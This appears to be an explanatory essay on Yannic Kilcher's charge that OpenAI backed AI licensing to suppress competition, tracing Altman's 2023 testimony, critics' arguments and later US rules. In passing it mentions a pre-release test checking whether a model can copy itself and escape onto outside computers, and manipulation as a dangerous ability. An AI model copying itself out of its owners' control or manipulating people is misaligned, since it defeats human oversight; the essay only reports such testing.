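# Yannic Kilcher's criticism of Sam Altman's 2023 call for AI licensing

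## The May 2023 Senate hearing and what Altman proposed

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. His company had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and was the best-known firm in the industry that licensing would govern. Critics answered that market leaders ask for regulation because it holds back their competitors. One was Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube following. He said that November, in the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), that companies like OpenAI wanted regulation so that nobody would catch up with them.

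Licensing here means that nobody may build or release a model without a government permit, which the government can later withdraw. Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which firms steer the regulation that governs them to serve their own interests instead of the public's. This can happen when a regulator relies on the industry for staff and expertise and comes to share its views. It can also happen with honest officials, if the rules cost so much to obey that only an incumbent (a firm already leading the market) can afford them. A company with billions of dollars can easily pay for a legal and testing department that could bankrupt a ten-person startup.

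Kilcher holds a PhD in AI from ETH Zurich and is chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss startup that makes legal AI tools. His YouTube channel, which covers machine-learning research and news, had more than 230,000 subscribers in November 2023. He was also the public face of OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT.

### OpenAssistant and the market in the spring of 2023

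OpenAssistant began as an attempt to copy ChatGPT in the open. Kilcher told the Super Data Science Podcast that the organizers worked from an earlier OpenAI paper on a model named InstructGPT. The paper's method was to collect examples from people, train a language model further on them, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score on its answers. Outsiders lacked a good base model and, above all, the human examples, so the project built a website where volunteers could contribute examples, and trained chat models on the result. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, sponsored the work. The podcast's host introduced Kilcher as the project's leader, but Kilcher called himself "mostly the noisemaker" and said that other contributors had done considerably more of the work.

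The project's models were open-weight, so anyone could download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run them. People often call such models "open source", but the term is imprecise because the weights may come with restrictions and without the training data. Some of the OpenAssistant models were built on Meta's Llama models and had to carry over Llama's license terms. The project's data had freer terms, and Kilcher considered it the project's main success.

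OpenAI, by contrast, shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, its main investor, and sold access to the models over the internet. Kilcher recalls that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, no open model was remotely like it. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Open models less capable than GPT-4 were starting to appear around then. OpenAssistant published its paper in April, and groups at Together, MosaicML and Berkeley were releasing their own models.

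In early May a draft memo leaked from Google, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out of a firm's market. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose software and data had gone into several of the new open models, agreed only in part. The group argued that the technical moats were eroding and might never have been as deep as people supposed, but that the advantages of money and an established business would remain. It gave Google's hold on search as an example. The post's author used ChatGPT regularly but still knew few people who searched with Bing.

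The memo is relevant to the dispute because it suggests a possible motive for supporting licensing. If technology alone would not keep rivals out, a legal barrier would be more valuable to the leading companies than it had been a year before. This is only a reason for suspicion, since the memo came from Google and is not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI intended.

### The three-part plan

Altman testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law at most twelve days after the Hazy Research post, as the number of open models was growing.

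Altman testified beside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman gives the fullest version of his plan in an exchange with Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would enact as "queen or king for a day". Altman's first was an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke a license. His second was a set of safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One test OpenAI had used checks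 whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. His third was a requirement for audits by independent experts from neither the company nor the agency.

Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman replied. When Kennedy asked whether other people would be qualified, Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations. Nothing came of this at the hearing, but the exchange is awkward for anyone worried about regulatory capture, because a senator was asking the head of a leading AI company who should regulate AI companies.

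Kennedy also asked about money. Altman said that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". His answer is relevant to his personal motives in 2023, though he could still have wanted OpenAI to beat its competitors without owning shares. It is much less relevant to the company's motives, because OpenAI had a capped-profit commercial arm and Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in it that January.

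Marcus wanted an agency too, and in some respects a tougher one. He proposed a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. He worried about a product reaching 100 million people without any outside review. The agency would also monitor products after release and have the power to recall them. He asked for public funding for safety research as well.

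Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM favored what she called precision regulation, which governs particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself and sets the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so, and on licenses she said only "some of them, potentially". But she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a specialized agency. Still, the large companies did not make a common request, and licensing was OpenAI's position, not IBM's.

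### Where the line would fall

Any law of this sort needs a capability threshold, which is the level of ability (or computing power, as a proxy) above which the law applies. Much of the argument about Altman's motives depends on where he would have set it. A high threshold would cover only OpenAI, Google and a few others, while a low one would also cover the volunteers.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman to define the threshold above which a model would need a license. Altman said the easiest way would be to license every model that takes more than a set amount of computing power to make, and to adjust the amount over time, for instance downward as algorithms become more efficient. He preferred a list of abilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability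 to help create novel biological agents.

Persuasion is an odd choice of threshold, because Marcus had already told the senators about an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Read literally, the threshold might have covered models that were already in use. Yet Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono shortly before that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and not for what current models could do. He gave Ossoff the examples off the cuff, after offering to follow up in writing, so it would be unfair to read much into them, but they do suggest that he had not settled on a threshold.

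Altman was clearer about smaller developers. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by small companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale, and that less capable models could proceed under "a different framework". When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked what dangers an agency might bring, Altman answered that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't".

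Altman added in both answers that smaller developers might still have to follow some rules, and he reminded Welch that a smaller model can also do great harm. This partial exemption depended on how capable a model was, not who made it, so an open-source group whose model crossed the threshold would have needed a license like anyone else. While OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, it is hard to see how an open-source group could have obeyed an order to withdraw its model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

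Altman's written testimony differs slightly from his spoken answers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Registration can be a far lighter duty than licensing, since a developer may only have to tell the government what it is building, without waiting for permission. The written testimony does not mention small firms or open-source developers, but Altman gave assurances about both in his spoken answers.

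Five weeks after the hearing, Altman (2023) answered senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record*. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, those likely to surpass "models that have been previously shown to be safe". Under that wording, the threshold would rise as more capable models were shown to be safe, and a newcomer whose model only matched one of them would fall below it. He compared the idea to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Those are reasonable precedents for dangerous products, though a critic could reply that none of these industries is easy for a newcomer to enter.

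Altman also listed what he had not worked out, including how to define the models covered and how to keep unnecessary regulation from burdening smaller firms. The charge of self-interest depends most on those two points. The tests were also unfinished. Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests a model must pass before release, and Altman sent a description of OpenAI's own review process, which sometimes used numerical targets and sometimes a broader judgment that the company understood the risks well enough. He expected technical work at OpenAI and other leading labs to evolve alongside public policy. An agency opened in 2023 would probably have had to take its first tests from the companies it licensed.

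### Who raised capture at the hearing

Right after Altman's answer to Welch, Marcus named regulatory capture as "the other obvious peril". He described rules that look like action but "keep out the little players" because only the big ones can bear the burden. He said he fully agreed with Altman's answer and wanted to add this risk to the list, but he did not treat it as a reason to give up on an agency.

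Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been true in America for a hundred years. He preferred to let private citizens sue AI companies for the harm they cause. Altman said he thought people could already sue, and welcomed clearer laws. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more.

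According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the subcommittee, worried that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and shut out competition. He also worried that the companies' people would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. He nonetheless thought the industry's willingness to take part was genuine, and Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity about the dangers. But a sincere request for safety rules can produce rules that only rich companies can meet.

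Booker asked Altman about the concentration of AI development. Altman said that few companies would be able to train frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability of their time, because of the resources required. He saw danger in that but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer developers to watch closely. He wanted any new rules to preserve startups that were building their own models. But when Booker doubted that such a centralized technology could spread opportunity, Altman pointed to businesses that were building products on OpenAI's models. These businesses were OpenAI's customers, unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, who were trying to do without OpenAI.

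## What Kilcher said, and the argument it makes

Kilcher made his most pointed comment on OpenAI and regulation in a post on X, where he called OpenAI petty and described asking for regulation as "a classic move of market leaders to suppress all competition". The post appears in a collection of reactions to the Senate hearing, but its exact date is uncertain. Some posts in the collection are older than the hearing, so Kilcher may have been reacting to OpenAI's general support for regulation rather than to Altman's testimony.

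Kilcher called the move "classic" because he saw it as part of a pattern: companies at the top of a market, as OpenAI was, often ask for rules that hurt their rivals. He did not mention open source, and his reasoning would also apply to a bank or an airline that asked for new rules. Altman's eagerness for regulation made a better impression in Washington. Blumenthal told reporters after the hearing that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" and praised his willingness to commit to specific action, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

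Kilcher also made a video about the hearing. He titled it "OpenAI suggests AI licenses" in *Yannic Kilcher Videos (Audio Only)*, the podcast edition of his YouTube channel, and gave it a one-line description with a link to another video on the hearing. The link probably leads to *AI Senate Hearing* (2023), a 50-minute episode that Tim Scarfe's podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk, released on the day Altman testified. Nobody seems to have published a transcript of Kilcher's video, and its title is neutral, so the video cannot count as evidence of what he thought.

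Kilcher most likely made the video within about three weeks of the hearing. His podcast's episode list dates it August 28, 2023, but a long run of other episodes has the same date, including one on the launch of GPT-4 in March, so he must have uploaded a backlog that day. In the running order, the video comes two places before one in which he advertised a conference on June 7.

The previous episode was a news roundup, and its outline lists several stories about commercial pressure on OpenAI. Kilcher spent about four and a half minutes on the leaked Google memo, then moved to a report that OpenAI had lost $540 million. Later items covered comments by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on safety and competition, and OpenAI's attempt to trademark "GPT". The outline gives the topics he had been reading about in May but not his opinions of them.

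### The November 2023 interview

Kilcher's fullest statement came six months after the hearing, in an interview that the Super Data Science Podcast published on November 21, 2023. The host, Jon Krohn, described two camps. One holds that proprietary AI is safer because its owner can control who uses it if it becomes dangerous. The other, to which Krohn thought Kilcher belonged, holds that developers should release everything they can so that as many people as possible can look for risks. Kilcher agreed and said, without giving examples, that the open camp had historically been right in almost every case.

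He then reversed the argument about control, saying that if the technology is proprietary, "the proprietary will be able to control the rest". He gave regulation as an example, claiming that the big proprietary providers in any field completely draft every big regulation and lobby for it. This charge is broader than the one in his post, where market leaders ask for rules but do not write them. It is also too sweeping to be literally true, and he did not name a regulation that fit it.

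Kilcher then described two groups that he thought benefit from alarm about AI. The first was companies like OpenAI, which he said want as much regulation as possible to "make sure that no one catches up with us". He was mockingly imitating OpenAI, not quoting anyone at the company. The second was "all the doomers and all the forever criticizers", "doomers" being a dismissive name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. He said they get attention by expressing extreme opinions, and get clicks and then money by pointing out flaws in language models. He concluded that so many people have an interest in predicting doom that the matter "needs to be adjusted at the receiving end", apparently meaning that listeners should allow for the speaker's motives.

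In the November interview, Kilcher described how he thought regulation works in general, with OpenAI as an example. He did not mention Altman, the hearing or licensing when he talked about OpenAI's motives, so quoting the interview as his reply to Altman's plan would be a mistake. He also did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the post or in this part of the interview, although companies drafting their own rules would be a clear case of it.

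### Openness and catastrophic risk

Kilcher had already supported open release before November. In the spring of 2023, he talked with Scarfe about ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's published description of the conversation, both men supported distributing models widely so that researchers and users could understand, improve and constrain them. Both also thought that regulation and oversight still mattered, but that restricting progress was misguided and unlikely to succeed.

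The description attributes every opinion to the two men jointly and quotes neither, so it is weak evidence of Kilcher's exact position. If it is roughly right, though, he did not oppose all regulation. For instance, a requirement to report on a model's safety would fit those views better than a requirement to get a permit before releasing it.

Both men also doubted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would threaten human existence. They did expect models to become very capable in narrow areas, sometimes in ways people could not understand. About 22 minutes of the recording concern superintelligence and the fear of it, so Kilcher had already spent some time discussing the subject by the spring.

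In November he was less willing to discuss it. When Krohn asked how serious a problem alignment would be, Kilcher distinguished two meanings of the word. One is getting an assistant to understand a request and do the right amount of work on it, which he strongly favored for practical reasons. The other is making sure that an AI system shares human ethics or does not destroy humanity. "I don't know how to engage with that, honestly," he said. In his experience such discussions turned into philosophy within half a sentence, and he parodied their jargon. He did say that a model that respects human rights and uses proper language is probably better than one that doesn't.

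Kilcher declined to argue about alignment, which leaves a gap in his case against OpenAI. Altman's examples of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create biological agents or models copying themselves onto outside computers, were more concrete than the ones Kilcher made fun of. Kilcher's response addressed neither ability, and someone who finds talk of superintelligence hopelessly vague could still want models tested for both.

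He was also impatient with critics who warned about smaller dangers. In August 2023 he made a video about a supermarket's recipe bot that had suggested a recipe for chlorine gas, an episode covered in Gizmodo. He called it "a prime example of intellectual dishonesty of journalists and AI critics" and linked to a recipe bot of his own. Three months later, he told Krohn that critics of language models were after clicks.

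### Meta's motives

Kilcher was just as ready to see a commercial motive in a company whose conduct he liked. Krohn said Llama 2, the open-weight model Meta released that July, had completely changed his opinion of the company. Kilcher agreed that the releases were good, and found it strange that Meta was becoming the most open company while OpenAI was becoming the most closed. He compared companies to soccer teams, whose players change every few years while the fans stay loyal to the name. He gave some credit to Meta researchers, including Yann LeCun, who he was sure had pushed hard for open releases.

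But he also called the releases "a strategy", and he saw two ways Meta could profit. If Meta gave developers free tools, they might build apps that Meta could offer on its own platforms, perhaps in augmented reality. He thought this had always been the point of releasing TensorFlow and PyTorch, the free software libraries from Google and Meta that most machine-learning developers used. The releases also hurt Meta's competitors. OpenAI and Google were spending enormous sums on their models, and customers who found Llama 2 good enough would not pay for a bigger one. He said this at least pushed prices down, and he thought the tactic was already working.

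### The argument in steps

Kilcher never set out his case in full. Put together from the post and the interview, with the gaps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. OpenAI led the market. Kilcher says so in effect, since he puts OpenAI among the "market leaders" in the post and talks in the interview about others catching up with it.
2. Open models threatened that lead. He says in the interview that Meta's free models were taking business from OpenAI and Google, but he does not link this to OpenAI's support for regulation. The post refers only to "all competition".
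3. Licensing would burden challengers more than it burdened OpenAI. He does not say this. He says that regulation suppresses competition but never explains how, and he does not discuss licensing.
4. OpenAI knew this and asked for licensing for that reason. He states the motive plainly in both places, though he speaks of regulation in general.
5. The safety case for licensing therefore deserves less weight. He comes close to this when he says that listeners should adjust for the interests of people who warn of doom.

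Of these claims, Kilcher's most explicit is about OpenAI's motive, which is also the hardest to establish. He supports this claim with one generalization about market leaders and another about who writes regulation. If most dominant companies that ask for regulation want to hold back rivals, it is reasonable to suspect the same of OpenAI at first. But these generalizations cannot show what Altman intended, since a company can sincerely believe that its product is dangerous and also expect to gain from rules about it.

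The largest gap in Kilcher's argument is that he doesn't explain how licensing would hurt challengers more than OpenAI. One of two possible explanations is the cost of compliance, which burdens small developers most. This fits OpenAssistant well, but it doesn't fit Meta, which could easily afford to comply and is the only challenger Kilcher describes as taking OpenAI's business.

The other explanation is that licensing conflicts with open release, because a developer that loses its license cannot take back weights it has already published. A strict licensing rule could therefore stop Meta from releasing its best models openly, however much it spent on compliance. This explanation fits the rest of Kilcher's thinking better, because such a rule would protect OpenAI from the free models that he thought were driving its prices down. But Kilcher did not make this argument, and crediting him with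 it would make his case seem stronger than it was.

Altman's proposed exemption for less capable models is also a possible objection to either version of the argument. The exemption was public by the day of the hearing, when Pirate Wires (2023) reported that smaller, open-source models would ideally fall outside the scheme. Kilcher might have answered that the exemption would end as soon as an open model became good enough to compete with OpenAI's best, or that a promise made at a hearing would not make it into law. His claim that big companies write the rules suggests the second answer. But he doesn't address the exemption in the quoted words of the post or in his remarks on regulation in the interview.

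The conclusion about safety can be weak or strong. The weak version is that listeners should not treat OpenAI's own warnings as good evidence that AI is dangerous, because the company may profit from the alarm. That is sensible, and it is close to what Kilcher said about listeners making adjustments. The strong version is that the dangers are not real or do not justify regulation. This does not follow from OpenAI's motives, since a self-interested warning can still be correct.

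To support the strong reading further, Kilcher needs to explain why people with nothing to sell give similar warnings. His remark about clicks and money offers an explanation, but a weak one. It may fit some commentators, but he applies it to a whole group without naming anyone, and YouTubers who defend AI against its critics have the same incentive.

Kilcher did not always treat a selfish motive as a reason to reject what a company does. He thought Meta released its models partly to damage OpenAI and Google, and he welcomed the releases anyway. A defender of OpenAI could likewise argue that if licensing would make people safer, it should not matter that OpenAI would also benefit.

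Kilcher could reasonably have replied, though he did not, that anyone can download Llama 2 and find out whether it is useful, so nobody has to trust Meta's reasons for releasing it. In 2023 outsiders could not check OpenAI's warnings about future models this way. They had to rely more on the company's word, so its motives mattered more.

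## Whether the argument holds

OpenAI's lead in 2023 is the easiest part of Kilcher's argument to accept. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that thousands of apps ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model by the middle of that year. Google was far richer and might have overtaken OpenAI, but a company can want to protect a lead it isn't sure of keeping.

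It is less clear that open models threatened the lead. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives examples of how fast AI models spread. Within a week of Meta's restricted release of the first Llama in February 2023, users had posted its weights on several websites. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training Llama on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. But later research suggested that this kind of copying fails to match the larger model. Kilcher's remarks about Llama 2 contain a fair reply, which is that a free model only has to be good enough for customers to stop paying for a better one.

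Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulation and treated rapid copying as a danger. They named OpenAssistant among the projects trying to reproduce ChatGPT. The spread of open models could therefore worry OpenAI for commercial reasons and safety researchers for different ones, so it is weak evidence of which worry led Altman to ask for licensing.

### The cost of a license

Suppose a license costs every applicant $5 million. That is half the budget of a startup with $10 million to spend, but only 0.5% of the budget of a company with $1 billion. A developer whose models fall below the capability threshold pays nothing, so the fixed cost hurts only small developers whose models are above it, and in 2023 there were probably none. Altman had said he wanted to spare smaller developers, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations,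 which was perhaps more than anyone had yet used.

Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, was far below the suggested threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan reported that it took 384 Nvidia A100 chips and 60 days to train, and they estimated the cost at less than $1 million. At the hourly prices they gave, training would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but bulk buyers generally pay less. Even if every chip had run at its full rated speed for all 60 days, the chips would have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

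Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing rests on the falling cost of training a model of any given ability. In image recognition, that cost fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If the licensing threshold stays fixed, small groups will eventually cross it, and a developer that can train a model for $1 million may then need a $5 million license to release it. This is a much better version of the burden premise than anything Kilcher offered.

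They also argued that licensing would help for a few years at most. Criminals would ignore it, and as training became cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance of data centers to catch them. The worry about competition could still apply even if criminals evaded licensing, because a startup that wants customers and investors has to obey the law. Licensing could therefore hold back legitimate competitors without stopping dangerous ones.

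Whether licensing would have burdened OpenAI's challengers depends heavily on how the threshold would change over time, and Altman had not settled that. At the hearing, he suggested lowering it as algorithms improved, which would require more small developers to get licenses. In his written answers, he described raising it once stronger models proved safe, which would let small developers build models somewhat behind the leaders' without a license.

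The case for accepting some burden is that punishment may come too late. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. If a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, a fine after its release would do little good. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work and could be excessive for the models of 2023.

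They also admitted, as critics feared, that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licenses, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Four of the 24 authors had OpenAI affiliations. The paper cautions that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim in it, but people at OpenAI clearly knew that licensing might entrench their company. Altman had shown the same awareness in his answer to Welch. This supports Kilcher's argument about what OpenAI knew, but not his argument about why it acted.

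### Conditions that open developers cannot meet

The main problem for open weights is that a license could require a developer to recall a model or monitor its use, which OpenAI can do but an open developer can't, however much it spends. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies that support open models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

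A government could leave out such conditions and instead test a model once, before release, and let the developer publish the weights if the model passed. That would remove the impossible demand, but a careful regulator would still set open models a harder test, because nobody can undo a release. This irreversibility makes some license conditions impossible for open models to meet, and it is also a good reason for caution about releasing them. So the burden on open developers is real, but it does not prove that someone designed the rule to hurt them.

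Anderljung and colleagues considered stricter rules for open models than Altman's assurances to open-source developers would suggest. They noted that someone could take an open model just below the threshold and train it further until it passed. One possible solution, they wrote, was to set minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, these requirements could start at 10^24, while closed models of the same size would have none. Falcon would still have been exempt, but not by much. This difference in treatment is the best support in the 2023 proposals for the idea that licensing would burden OpenAI's open competitors most.

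### The rules that arrived

Something close to licensing came to the US in June 2026, and it first held up two of the industry's leaders. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release, but stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, the two most advanced models of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice the public lost access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

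On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post published that day, said events had confirmed its author's view that the voluntary order really created a preapproval regime. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

If Kilcher's argument is right, a system like this should hurt challengers most. Instead, Anthropic lost 19 days and OpenAI lost 12. This is an imperfect test of his argument, because Altman had proposed an agency with known standards, while the administration acted case by case and kept its framework secret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Such a system can also distort competition through favoritism. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could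 block one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. A small company without political allies in Washington might do badly then, even if compliance cost it nothing.

All three models were closed, so their owners could cut off access when the government intervened. An open model would have been harder to withdraw. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

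New York took a different approach in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that the law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If complying cost the same hypothetical $5 million, every covered company would spend less than 1% of its annual revenue on it. Volunteers like those at OpenAssistant would pay nothing, and a company such as Meta could publish a framework without giving up open weights.

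The RAISE Act shows that a safety law can avoid burdening small developers, but it isn't a test of licensing because it does not require a permit. Its revenue threshold also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, a case Altman had warned Welch about.

### Motive and merit

Even if OpenAI sought licensing only because it would benefit, that would not make licensing a bad idea, though Kilcher's suspicion of the company can easily lead to that conclusion. A bridge inspector may want stricter inspection laws because they bring in work, and the bridges may still be unsafe.

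In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called a common form of this situation "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked the same laws because these shut their legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought that regulation lasts best when it is backed by both kinds of supporter, one group with a moral argument and another with a commercial interest. The bootleggers' profits do not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol, but they give lawmakers a reason to read the details closely, since a commercial backer will care most about who has to stop selling.

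The safety researchers who wanted AI licensing are the obvious Baptists. OpenAI could have been a bootlegger, a Baptist or both. Kapoor and Narayanan called the lobbying for licensing a form of regulatory capture, but most of their case does not depend on anyone's motives. If licensing is unenforceable and makes AI riskier by concentrating it in a few companies, it is bad policy even if its supporters are sincere.

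Experts on AI policy did not generally share Kilcher's main worry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, reported on 17 anonymous interviews from January and February of that year with people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Two of them independently sorted the transcripts by theme.

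Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were doubtful. One said that AI developers were not trying to build regulatory barriers to competition, because they had not yet sold their products successfully. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer came closer to Kilcher's view, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to meet the same standard.

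Seventeen opinions from outside the companies are not enough to establish what Altman intended, and the remark about sales is less convincing now than when it was made. The study's definition of capture is more useful. Wei and colleagues define it as industry influence that results in a policy that harms the public interest, whether the rules are too weak or too strict. Altman's request was not capture under this definition, because Congress did not adopt it. A clearer case would be a company talking lawmakers out of a useful safety rule.

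They also questioned the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which had sponsored OpenAssistant. Kilcher had a similar but smaller stake, because he was the public face of OpenAssistant and strict licensing might have stopped it. If listeners should discount OpenAI's warnings because of its interests, they should discount these accusations too.

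### OpenAI's conduct after the hearing

OpenAI's behavior in Europe does not fit Kilcher's claim that such companies want as much regulation as possible. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to classify general-purpose models like GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act, a classification that would have brought heavier duties. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the act, then backed down within days. A selfish company would act this way, opposing rules for products it already sold while supporting rules for later ones. But Altman had told the Senate that he did not want licenses for current models, so the lobbying also fits his stated beliefs.

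In July 2023 Bloomberg reported on an internal OpenAI policy memo that supported government licenses for developers of advanced AI. The memo makes it less likely that Altman's testimony was only a show for the senators. But it is little evidence of OpenAI's motive, because a company could have written it out of fear of AI or to keep out rivals.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the US lead in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open-weight model that January, which would have given OpenAI more reason to want licensing if its aim was to suppress open models. The reversal therefore counts against the idea that OpenAI had a settled plan to use licensing to block competitors. OpenAI may still have acted out of self-interest, since an approval rule could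 also have delayed its own releases. Or Altman may have come to believe that falling behind China was the greater danger.

That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had said in January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, so the release could reflect a sincere change of mind. It also fits Kilcher's explanation of Meta's strategy, which is to give away good models to take business from rivals. OpenAI kept its best models closed, so it gave up little in either case.

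Altman continued to oppose approvals in 2026. In early June he urged lawmakers to reject them and to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 later that month, it said that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). OpenAI was by then defending its own launch schedule, but Altman's objection was consistent with what he had said a year earlier, before the government delayed any of the company's models.

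The open letter of July 24, 2026, which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition", brought OpenAI closer to its old critics. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported 25 signatories at the launch, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI joined within about a day, when *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) listed it among 32 signatories. By August 3 there were more than 270, including Google. Anthropic did not sign, but *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported its statement that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

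Signing was odd for a company bent on using regulation against open models, but OpenAI gave up almost nothing by signing and had open models of its own to protect. Other signatories also had commercial interests. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia.

In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules again. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wanted independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before a model is deployed. He also supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI could afford these requirements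 more easily than most companies, but audits aimed at the largest companies would do little to keep small ones out. The evaluations before deployment are harder to judge. If each company decides for itself whether its model passes, they are much weaker than a license. If the government decides, OpenAI is again asking for something close to what Altman proposed in 2023, even though he had urged Congress to reject it just three months earlier.

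## How the argument spread among open-source developers

Three other people in the collection of reactions that includes Kilcher's post interpreted Altman's proposal much as he did. Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it rent seeking, the economists' term for using politics to gain money a company could not earn in open competition. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, called it regulatory capture. Alexandros Marinos, a software entrepreneur, said that incumbents feared open source.

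Kilcher's wording is closest to Weissmann's, since both describe a trick that a leading firm in any industry might try. Only Marinos named open source as the threat. Open-source developers later argued that licensing was a weapon against open models in particular, which resembles Marinos's version more than Kilcher's.

People with no connection to open-source AI reached the same conclusion that week. A writer for National Review, reacting to a Reuters preview of the testimony, assumed Altman wanted to keep his product in the lead. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* warned of "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" and said compliance costs would hinder competition.

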